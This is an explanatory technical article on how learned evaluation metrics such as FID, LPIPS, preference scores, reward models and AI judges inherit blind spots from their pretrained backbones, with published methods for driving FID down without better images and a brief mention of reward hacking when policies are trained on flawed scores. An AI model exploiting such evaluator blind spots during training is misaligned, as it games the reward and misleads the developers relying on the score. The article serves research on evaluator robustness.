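# How Learned Evaluation Metrics Inherit the Blind Spots of Their Networks

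## How a network's features become a score

A learned evaluation metric uses a neural network, usually one first trained for a different task, to score images, text or other output. Researchers use these metrics to compare generative models and, increasingly, to train them. The scores often track human judgment well enough to be useful, but sometimes they diverge from it. For example, the usual metric for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and a lower FID is supposed to mean better images. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a pattern of plainly visible noise that lowered the FID of a generator's images from 3.31 to 2.56.

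FID is an evaluator, meaning any system that gives outputs a score or a preference. An evaluator's backbone is the pretrained network inside it, and its readout turns the backbone's internal numbers into a score. Reward models and AI judges, which grade language models' answers, are also evaluators with these two parts.

### Features, and why evaluators borrow them

A feature is one of the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. An image classifier takes the color values of every pixel and recombines them, layer after layer, until the last layer outputs a probability for each category. Without that last layer, the network turns an image into a list of features.

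Inception-v3, the backbone of FID, is such a classifier. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and reported that its five best guesses missed the right category only 5.6% of the time. The network's feature list has 2,048 entries. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three colors has 268,203 values, so many different pictures must end up with almost the same list.

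Evaluators borrow these lists because comparing raw pixels works badly. For example, blurring a photograph changes its look a lot but its pixel values only a little. Human ratings would be a better guide, but they cost money, and a project rarely has enough of them to train a large network from scratch.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, measured how much borrowed network features help. They showed people a small image patch and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. Averaged over six test sets, simple distances between classifier features matched people's answers 67% to 69% of the time. Older formulas that don't use a trained network reached 63% to 64%, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the architecture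 alone does not explain the result. The kind of training mattered less. Networks trained without labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles cut from photographs, did about as well as classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that learning to predict important structure in the world also produces a measure of visual similarity. If they are right, borrowing a network's features for a metric is sensible. The metric still scores below humans, and an average over thousands of patches doesn't show which distortions account for the difference.

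### The shared design

Write $\phi$ for the backbone and $g$ for the readout. The score of an output $x$ is then

$$\text{score}(x) = g(\phi(x)).$$

The readout $g$ receives only the features, so it must give two inputs with the same features the same score, and refitting it on more human ratings would not help. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) exploited this by starting from random noise and adjusting each image for 100 steps until its Inception features nearly matched those of a real photograph. The images still looked like noise, but at ImageNet size the set had a very low FID of 1.05.

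A difference can be present in the features and still disappear when the readout turns them into a score. FID is a good example.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, designed FID to compare a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones. They ran the real images through Inception-v3, kept the features from its last pooling layer, and computed the mean of those features and their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. They did the same for 50,000 generated images. Then they treated each cloud of features as a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution that a mean and a covariance fully describe, and took the squared distance between the two:

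$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

$m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the real ones. The first term is the squared distance between the centers of the two clouds. The second compares their spread ($\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix). With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(m - m_w)^2 + (s - s_w)^2$, where $s$ and $s_w$ are the standard deviations. The formula uses only the mean and covariance, so two clouds of quite different shapes can have an FID of zero. That error would come from the readout rather than from Inception-v3.

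Heusel and colleagues also checked that FID responds sensibly to damaged images. They added random noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of faces, and FID rose steadily as each disturbance grew. This is consistent with the opening example, because Gao and colleagues searched specifically for a pattern that would lower FID, whereas ordinary noise is not chosen to lower it.

The FID formula does not require Inception-v3. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) treats the backbone as a variable, which makes FID one of a family of metrics, the one that uses Inception. Researchers can therefore change the backbone, keep the readout fixed, and see how the score changes.

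### Readouts that learn from human choices

FID has no parameters that anyone fitted to human opinion. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, does. It comes from the same work by Zhang and colleagues, and it measures how different two images look:

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0ij}\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

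Both images go through the backbone. At layer $l$, the features form a grid of height $H_l$ and width $W_l$. Each position $(i,j)$ has one feature vector per image, $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{ij}$ for the first and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0ij}$ for the second, both rescaled to unit length. The formula subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies each entry of the difference by the matching weight in $w_l$ (written $\odot$), and sums the squares of the results. It then averages these sums over positions and adds the averages across layers.

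Only the weights in this distance are trained. To fit them, Zhang and colleagues used judgments from a dataset of 484,000 human judgments and a small extra network that takes the distances of the two distorted copies and predicts which copy people chose. There are 1,472 weights when the backbone is VGG, an ImageNet classifier. A larger weight makes a feature count for more and a weight of zero removes it, but no weight can add a feature that VGG does not compute. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the training change the entire network. That version did better on distortions like those in the training data but worse on the outputs of real image-processing software, which is a reason to keep the backbone fixed.

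Scores for text-to-image models need to take the prompt into account, and many build on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of features of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions from the internet. In each batch, CLIP had to match the images to their captions. Training made the features of true pairs more similar and those of false pairs less similar, so the similarity between an image's features and a caption's features measures how well the caption fits the image.

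An image can match its caption without being one people like. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that plain CLIP agreed with human preferences only 65.1% of the time on their test set. They then retrained the last 20 layers of the image network and the last 11 of the text network on 645,090 human choices between images made from the same prompt. Agreement rose to 83.3%, above the 78.1% that one person reaches in predicting another's choices. They kept the same similarity as the readout, so nearly all the learning took place inside the backbone.

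The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small model on top of CLIP's image features that rates a picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argue that CLIP's features are too limited for judging preference, and instead attach a small readout network to Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). *Cosmos 3* (2026), which presents a family of models for generating images and video, evaluates its pictures with both HPSv3 and the LAION score.

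### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model applies the same idea to text. Its backbone is a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of writing. Such a model normally ends in a layer that gives every possible next token a score. For the reward models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar design as the common one today, in which a small linear layer computes the reward from the network's internal state at the last token of the response. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) explains that reward models start from pretrained models because matching human preferences takes a broad command of language.

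The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another model) preferred. To get from scores to preferences, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out, the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ is $\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, where $r$ is the reward, $x$ the prompt, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss that training minimizes, in the notation of *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), is

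$$L_{BT}(x, y^w, y^l) = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\right),$$

with $y^w$ for the winning response and $y^l$ for the losing one. Equal rewards mean a predicted probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the winner leads by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to every reward leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. Any feature that separates preferred outputs from rejected ones in the data will lower the loss, whether or not the annotators had that feature in mind. A reward model can therefore go wrong because of its preference data even if its backbone is excellent.

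An AI judge skips the special training. Someone writes an instruction, often with a rubric (a list of criteria and what each is worth), and a general-purpose language or vision-language model replies with a grade or picks the better of two outputs. The readout is then the instruction together with the rule for getting a number out of the reply. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge of this kind from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The prompt asks whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

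$$\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to improve the wording of the question automatically.

In none of these designs did the backbone start out as a judge of quality:

| Evaluator | Backbone | What the backbone first learned to do | Readout | Does fitting the score change the backbone? |
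|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception-v3 | Sort photographs into 1,000 categories | Distance between two Gaussians | No |
| LPIPS | VGG, AlexNet or SqueezeNet | Sort photographs into 1,000 categories | Weighted distance between features | No, in the version with fitted weights only |
| Human Preference Score v2 | CLIP | Match images with captions | Similarity of image and text features | Yes, in the later layers |
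| Reward model | Language model | Predict the next token | One linear layer | Usually |
| AI judge | Language or vision-language model | Predict the next token, then follow instructions | Instruction, rubric and rule for extracting a grade | No |

### From a score to a training signal

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model on a score. The model in training, called the policy, produces some outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. For a language model that gets one score at the end of each response, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives an objective that reduces to $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, the average reward $R$ over the responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$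 gives to prompts $x$. Quality affects this objective only through $R$. If a flawed response gets the same reward as a sound one, training does not favor the sound one, and if the flawed response gets a higher reward, training favors the flaw.

Alignment pipelines, the stages of training and testing meant to make a language model helpful and safe, use such scores in several places. The best known is preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model scores answers in place of the people who supplied the comparisons. A cheaper variant has an AI model, rather than people, rank the candidate answers. For tasks without a single correct answer, such as writing or advice, developers can have an AI judge grade each response against a rubric and use the total as the reward. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, they don't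 need a learned evaluator.

People also use scores to make decisions outside the training loop. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* chose the final versions of its supervised models by reward-model score, because that score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. In safety evaluation, an AI judge often decides whether a response complied with a harmful request, because there are too many responses for people to read.

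Each of these uses depends on the score changing when something that matters to people changes. Which such changes don't affect the score, and is the backbone the cause?

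## What counts as a blind spot, and when it is inherited

A useful evaluator ignores most changes to its input. Renaming an image file or shifting the picture by one pixel should not alter the image's score. An invariance is a change that leaves a network's features, or a score, the same. Recognition depends on invariances, because a network must still recognize a dog that walks into the shade, even though nearly every pixel gets darker.

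An invariance is a blind spot only when people care about the difference that the metric misses. In a photo contest, a metric can safely give a landscape and its mirror image the same score. With chest X-rays, the same invariance would hide a heart on the wrong side. To identify a blind spot, we therefore need to know both the network's invariances and whose judgment the score is supposed to approximate.

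Weak sensitivity also counts as a blind spot. The score moves in the right direction but too little, so a small improvement elsewhere can outweigh a serious flaw. Excess sensitivity is a large change in score for a difference that people don't care about. An evaluator gives credit wrongly when its score improves for a change that people consider worthless or harmful, as FID's did for the noise pattern that Gao and colleagues built.

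| Change to the output | People's judgment | Score | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| New file name | Same | Same | Useful invariance |
| A sixth finger on a hand | Much worse | Same | Harmful invariance (a blind spot) |
| A sixth finger on a hand | Much worse | Slightly worse | Weak sensitivity (a blind spot) |
| Slightly different file compression | Same | Much worse | Excess sensitivity |
| Visible noise | Worse | Better | Wrongly given credit |

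Fixing one of these errors can cause another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this with networks that read handwritten digits. Developers often train such networks to keep their answer when pixel values change a little, which reduces excess sensitivity. But a small change in pixels can also turn one digit into another. In one case, altering 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, and networks trained this way still answered 3. Another network was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 87% of the test digits as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand within that limit until people read them differently, and the network agreed with people on only 12% of these images.

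Writing down which changes an evaluator should ignore is itself hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### Lost information and unread information

Once people have confirmed a blind spot, the next step is to find its cause. Because the score is $g(\phi(x))$, no readout $g$ can separate two inputs $a$ and $b$ to which the backbone $\phi$ gives the same features:

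$$\phi(a) = \phi(b) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\phi(a)) = g(\phi(b)) \quad \text{for every } g.$$

This is the factoring argument. It assumes that the features are exactly equal and that $g$ receives nothing else about the input. If developers retrain the backbone, as Wu and colleagues did with the later layers of CLIP, they get a new $\phi$ that may separate $a$ from $b$.

Suppose that people value an image by adding its structure (are the hands and buildings put together properly?) to its look (color, light and finish). Image A has structure 9 and look 6. Image B has structure 2 and look 8. Now take a backbone that outputs one number, the look plus a tenth of the structure:

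| | Structure | Look | Value to people | Backbone's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 9 | 6 | 15 | 6.9 |
| Image B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8.2 |

People prefer A, but the evaluator scores B higher. Rescaling can't fix the order, because every increasing function keeps 8.2 above 6.9. Reversing the scale would put A first, but it would also rank dull images above attractive ones with the same structure. A readout could instead give a high score specifically to 6.9, but the backbone also outputs 6.9 for an image with structure 0 and look 6.9. That image would get the same high score as A, although people value it less than half as much.

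A second backbone outputs two numbers, the look and a tenth of the structure, which gives (6, 0.9) for A and (8, 0.2) for B. A readout that adds them makes the same mistake as before. A readout that first multiplies the second number by 10 gets 15 and 10, exactly the scores people give. The second backbone keeps the information about structure that the first one lost, but the simple readout gives it only a tenth of the weight it needs.

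The repair also amplifies any noise in the features. An error of 0.3 in the second number becomes an error of 3 after the multiplication, so A could fall to 12 while B rises to 13. A difference that is very small in the backbone's features may therefore be unusable.

Whether information is unread also depends on which readouts are allowed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise with a measure of information that accounts for the observer's computing power. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses the same measure to compare networks. For a given family of allowed readouts, let $\ell_0$ be the lowest average loss that any readout in the family can reach when predicting people's judgments without the features, and $\ell_1$ the lowest with the features.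 The usable information is $\ell_0 - \ell_1$.

Suppose two features are each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and people like an output exactly when the signs agree. Multiplying the features predicts the judgment perfectly. But a readout that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability can do no better than predict 50% for every output, so the usable information for linear readouts is zero. This matters for reward models because their readout is usually one linear layer. Vision-language models can also have a visual detail in their features but answer as if it were missing.

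A blind spot is always inherited if the backbone has lost the information needed to avoid it. If the backbone keeps that information in a form an ordinary readout could use, the blind spot comes from the readout or the data used to train it. In harder cases, the backbone keeps the information so faintly, or in so tangled a form, that no practical readout can recover it. For anyone relying on the score, such a blind spot is also inherited, because it results from how the backbone encodes its input.

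### Model metamers

To find out what real networks discard, researchers can build model metamers and show them to people. A model metamer is an input built to produce the same features in a network as another, physically different input. The name comes from color science, where metamers are lights with different wavelengths that look identical. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, found that people could recognize metamers from the early layers of image and speech networks but not those from the deeper layers.

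In the larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started with 400 photographs from 16 categories and recorded each photograph's features $A$ at a chosen layer of a network. They then started from an image of random noise, with features $A'$, and adjusted its pixels, but not the network, over 24,000 steps to shrink the mismatch $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$. They kept the result only if its features matched the photograph's far better than chance, judged against a million random pairs, and the network put both images in the same category. People then saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked one of the 16 categories. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time, and people in an earlier laboratory pilot had classified 88.8% of natural images correctly.

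Feather and colleagues tested ten image classifiers this way, five of them trained on especially large datasets. Metamers from the first layers generally looked like the original photographs. Human recognition fell layer by layer and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like static. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. The result was the same for two speech networks, where listeners had to pick the word they heard from a list of 793. Four networks trained without labels showed the same decline, so category labels are not the cause. Training on images with altered textures, which makes a network depend more on shape, didn't improve human recognition.

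An evaluator that uses one of these late layers would have almost no basis for scoring a photograph of a bear differently from a patch of static. The noise images with a very low FID in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* were metamers of this kind for Inception-v3.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The others mostly failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Across 219 layers of various image networks, the more easily other networks recognized a layer's metamers, the more easily people did too. This suggests that many of the harmful invariances are specific to a single network and not required for recognition. If so, replacing the backbone should remove many blind spots of this type, though it may introduce new ones.

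*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether metamers depend on the quirks of single networks by matching the features of several networks at once. The procedure took ten steps on one network, ten on the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. An image that matches all of the networks can't depend on a gap that only one has. At a late layer, about 80% of the way through each network, other networks recognized 41.9% of the resulting metamers on average, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments. The method worked well for convolutional networks, which combine neighboring pixels step by step, but poorly for standard vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another. These recognition rates come from networks, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

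Adversarial training helps too. During training, developers search for tiny changes to an image that would make the network misclassify it, and train the network to classify the changed image correctly. In the experiments of Feather and colleagues, this made metamers clearly easier for people to recognize, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognize than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack was only weakly correlated with how recognizable the metamers were (0.31, not statistically significant).

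This doesn't contradict the result with handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues studied networks trained to ignore changes large enough to alter a digit, whereas adversarial training on photographs typically uses changes that people can't see. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) give a second reason for caution in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. They searched for images that kept one category unit's response nearly the same while changing an earlier stage of the network as much as possible. When they changed the pixels, people and other networks recognized the images from an adversarially trained network better than those from a standard one. That advantage shrank when they changed the deep layers instead, so the benefit of adversarial training depends on which stage of the network is changed.

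Metamers can serve as an audit tool, but they don't measure how often a blind spot matters. An optimizer had to search for thousands of steps to find them, and an ordinary image generator may never produce anything similar. They also match the original's features only approximately, so they demonstrate extreme insensitivity rather than strict loss. Strict loss does occur in Inception-v3, where some pictures must have exactly the same features because there are far more possible pictures than possible feature lists. An input picture takes about 2.1 million bits to store at 8 bits per color value, while its feature list takes only 65,536 at 32 bits per feature.

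### Why text judges rarely lose information outright

Text is different, because a short prompt takes few bits and a language model has thousands of numbers to store it in. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard language model is almost surely injective, meaning that no two prompts produce the same hidden state at the last token. The hidden state is the list of features that the model computes at a token.

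The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which the computation at each token uses only that token and earlier ones. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and real-analytic components, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. The model's initial parameters must be drawn from a continuous distribution, and training must take a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

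The proof takes two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and looks at the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the parameters $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2.$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has probability zero of hitting it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that separate the two prompts. A randomly initialized model therefore separates them with probability one. They also show that a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of parameters but can't compress a region with positive volume into the thin set, so training preserves the separation. Since there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

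They also searched six existing language models for collisions and found none among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, and their threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

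One can even reconstruct the text from the hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. But both methods use the states at all positions, while a typical reward model uses only the state at the last position.

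Real models don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Computers round numbers, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that the proof doesn't cover common training practices such as clipping gradients and updating in low precision. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with features rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. Some very long prompts must collide, because a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has fewer possible values than there are prompts of 3,900 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, although nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision and other multimodal models as an open problem, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens to the image inside a vision-language judge.

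Still, these exceptions are narrow. When a reward model gives a sound answer and a flawed one the same score, its backbone has usually turned them into different features, so some readout could tell them apart. But that readout might be useless in practice. A cryptographic hash function also turns different documents into different codes, and nobody could learn to grade essays from the codes.

### Weak sensitivity in language models

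The theorem guarantees that hidden states differ, but not how large the difference is. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences that were identical except for one token, such as 1847 in place of 1851, or ibuprofen in place of acetaminophen. A swap like this can make an answer wrong, yet in a model with a billion parameters, the hidden states stayed close through most layers and separated only near the end. When the swapped tokens were numbers, the hidden states stayed close even in the final layer.

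Jaiswal and colleagues also derive a bound on what a layer can do with two nearby states. Suppose the states are a distance $\delta$ apart, the layer magnifies distances by at most a factor $L$, and the correct outputs are a distance $C$ apart. Then at least one output must be wrong by

$$\frac{C - L\delta}{2}$$

or more. They prove this for the layers inside a transformer, but the reasoning carries over to a readout. If two answers deserve scores 4 points apart, their features differ by 0.1 and $L$ is 5, the scores can differ by only 0.5, and one of them is off by at least 1.75. Developers could raise $L$, but that would magnify every irrelevant difference as well, as in the two-image example.

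A small measured distance means little without a scale. Von Strauss found that raw distances tend to grow with depth because the hidden-state vectors get longer, and that they stay roughly stable after a correction for length. This may explain some of the late separation in *TIDE*. The closeness of number tokens in the final layer is harder to explain this way, since it goes against the trend.

Long inputs could make the problem worse. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove that for a broad class of decoder-only models, changing a small enough fraction of a prompt's tokens barely changes the output probabilities if the last token stays the same. This can apply to an AI judge that answers yes or no, because its prompt can end with the same instruction every time and its verdict comes from those probabilities.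 One wrong digit is a smaller fraction of a longer answer, so it could have less effect on the verdict. When Pasten and colleagues changed one digit in a sequence of 190 zeros to a one, none of the several models they tested changed its prediction of the next digit. Changes near the end of the sequence had the most effect, and early ones had almost none.

The proof doesn't establish how small the fraction has to be, so the result may not apply at the lengths judges usually handle. Keeping the prediction at zero is also a reasonable response to a single stray digit. The result makes it plausible that judges are only weakly sensitive to small errors in long answers, but it doesn't show that any given judge has this weakness.

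*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks (2024)* proves a sharper result for sequences that differ only by a repetition of the last token. Under certain conditions, their hidden states get closer as the sequences grow longer, until the gap falls below the computer's numerical precision. In the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues sampled for GPT-2, the smallest distances leveled off above zero as length increased. Von Strauss looked at the hardest pairs and found that they move closer together in longer contexts. Typical prompts can therefore stay well apart while a few near-identical pairs become practically impossible to distinguish.

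### Three tests of inheritance

A weak backbone can lower an evaluator's sensitivity score, but so can preference data, instructions or missing evidence, so the score alone doesn't identify the cause. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of the evaluator at a time.

One test is to swap the backbone and keep the rest of the metric. If the blind spot disappears when only the backbone changes, the old backbone was at least part of the cause. If it remains, the old backbone may still be a cause, because two backbones trained on similar data can have the same weakness. The swap rarely changes only the backbone, because another network has different features and the readout then needs new weights or an adapter. Almudévar and Ortega analyze the adapter approach, known as stitching, in which a small trained component translates one network's features for another network's readout.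 If the readout performs as well as it did with its own network, the first network's features contain what it needs. They stress that stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other, so a fair comparison of two backbones requires testing both.

**One test is to keep the backbone fixed and retrain the readout.** The new training data must contain the difference in question, with human judgments that reflect it. For an AI judge, the equivalent is to rewrite the instruction or rubric without changing the model. If the metric becomes sensitive to the difference on new examples, the backbone already had the information and the earlier readout did not use it. If the metric remains insensitive, the backbone may still have the information. A linear readout, for example, would fail on the two features whose signs have to agree, although they contain the full answer. Researchers should therefore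 try more flexible readouts before they conclude that the backbone lacks the information.

**One test for inheritance is whether the backbone had the same bias before it became an evaluator.** For a reward model, one can check which of two responses the original language model assigned a higher probability before preference training. For an image metric, one can check whether the original network already placed the two images close together. A match makes inheritance more likely, but the preference data might happen to have the same bias. If people tend to choose confident answers and the language model also gives them higher probability, either could explain why the reward model scores them higher. The evidence is much stronger when several evaluators are trained on the same preference data and their scores still differ in the same way their original backbones did.

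## Image-set metrics: what the Fréchet Inception Distance misses

FID is a good case for testing whether a metric inherits its network's blind spots, because researchers have changed both its network and its formula and compared the results with people's judgments. Some of FID's failures disappear when the network changes, others disappear when the formula changes, and at least one remains in both cases.

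### What FID responds to in a portrait

FID uses Inception-v3 features, which the network turns into scores for the ImageNet categories in a single linear step. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues therefore suspected that FID mostly compares which ImageNet categories the network detects in the two sets of images.

They began by mapping which parts of an image affect FID the most. FID has no value for a single image, so they computed the statistics for 50,000 real photographs and 49,999 generated images, and then added one more generated image. Inception-v3 computes each of its 2,048 features as an 8-by-8 map $A^k$ across the image before averaging the map into one number. For each map, they measured how strongly FID reacts to a change in it:

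$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\, \text{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2$$

The weighted sum of the maps, $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$, is a heatmap of the image regions that matter to FID.

The generated images were portraits from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones. The real photographs came from FFHQ, a dataset of faces. On average over 50,000 portraits, FID was more sensitive to the rest of the image than to the face. ImageNet has no category for faces or people, so Inception-v3 assigns a portrait to whatever category fits best, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and the heatmap covers the place where that object would be. ImageNet has several categories of cats, and the heatmaps for generated pictures of cats covered the animal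 much better.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked the heatmaps by adding noise to half the pixels in each image. FID rose more when the noise was in the half that the heatmap marked as important.

### Lowering FID without improving the images

If FID mostly compares detected categories, matching the categories should lower it even if the images get no better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by choosing among images StyleGAN2 had already produced. They counted how many of 50,000 real photographs Inception-v3 put in each category, then selected generated images to match those counts. FID for faces fell from 5.30 to 4.70. Across five datasets, it fell by 8% to 11%.

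This matched only the top category of each image. To match everything that FID measures, they weighted 250,000 generated images to make FID as low as possible, then drew 50,000 at random using the weights as probabilities. FID for faces dropped to 1.78, and the reductions across the five datasets ranged from 42% to 72%. A drop of 60% would normally count as a breakthrough and be obvious to the eye, but the new selection looked much like the old one. Visible flaws were about as common in the images with the largest weights as in those with the smallest, so the procedure had not simply removed the bad pictures.

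Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then kept the same selection of images and measured the Fréchet distance with other networks. The results for faces were:

| Network | What it learned to do | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Sort ImageNet photographs into categories | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Sort ImageNet photographs into categories | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
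| SwAV | Group ImageNet photographs without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

Only the percentages are comparable between rows, because each network has its own scale. ResNet-50 was not used to choose the images, yet the distance measured with it fell by more than a third. The apparent improvement therefore also appears with another network that learned the same categories, but mostly disappears with a network that learned something else.

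A reverse test kept Inception-v3 and changed the formula. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares two sets of images using the similarities between pairs of images, without fitting Gaussians. KID for faces fell by 87.5%, even though the weights had been chosen to lower FID. A variant of KID that in principle responds to any difference between two feature distributions fell by 88.1%. Since a more sensitive formula didn't reveal the problem, this is strong evidence that the problem comes from the backbone.

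The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses features from a network trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at a point where the two had similar FID and variety. The faces from Projected FastGAN had many more distortions, which agrees with a human preference study by Sauer and colleagues, who developed the method. StyleGAN2 also scored about 40% better on the CLIP-based distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the discriminator leaked information about ImageNet categories to the generator. If so, FID was a poor check on this training, because Inception-v3 was also trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs.

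### Comparing FID with human judgments

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected human judgments on a much larger scale. They tested 41 image generators on four datasets: small pictures of objects (CIFAR10), ImageNet, faces (FFHQ) and bedrooms (LSUN-Bedroom). 1,036 people gave more than 207,000 answers.

At least 25 people tested each generator. They saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated, knowing that exactly half were real. Participants saw 40 practice images and then 200 test images, and learned the correct answer after each one. A generator's score is the human error rate, the share of all 200 test images that people got wrong. A rate of 50% means people did no better than guessing.

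By this measure, diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps, produced the most realistic images on every dataset except faces, where they were level with GANs. On ImageNet, the error rate was 33.0% for DiT-XL-2 with strong guidance and 30.9% for LDM, both diffusion models, compared with 21.2% for GigaGAN and 15.3% for StyleGAN-XL, both GANs. Yet GANs often had the better FID. Except on CIFAR10, no common metric using Inception-v3 features correlated strongly with the human results.

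In the study's comparison of GANs for faces, people misjudged 21.5% of images in the test of StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN2, and 12.0% in the test of Projected GAN.

FID rewards variety as well as realism, while the human test measured only realism. But a lack of variety doesn't seem to explain why diffusion models scored worse on FID. Stein and colleagues measured variety on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. Within each category, GigaGAN's variety was further from that of real photographs than most diffusion models' variety was, but GigaGAN still had a better FID. They also found no sign that people were mistaking unusual photographs for generated ones.

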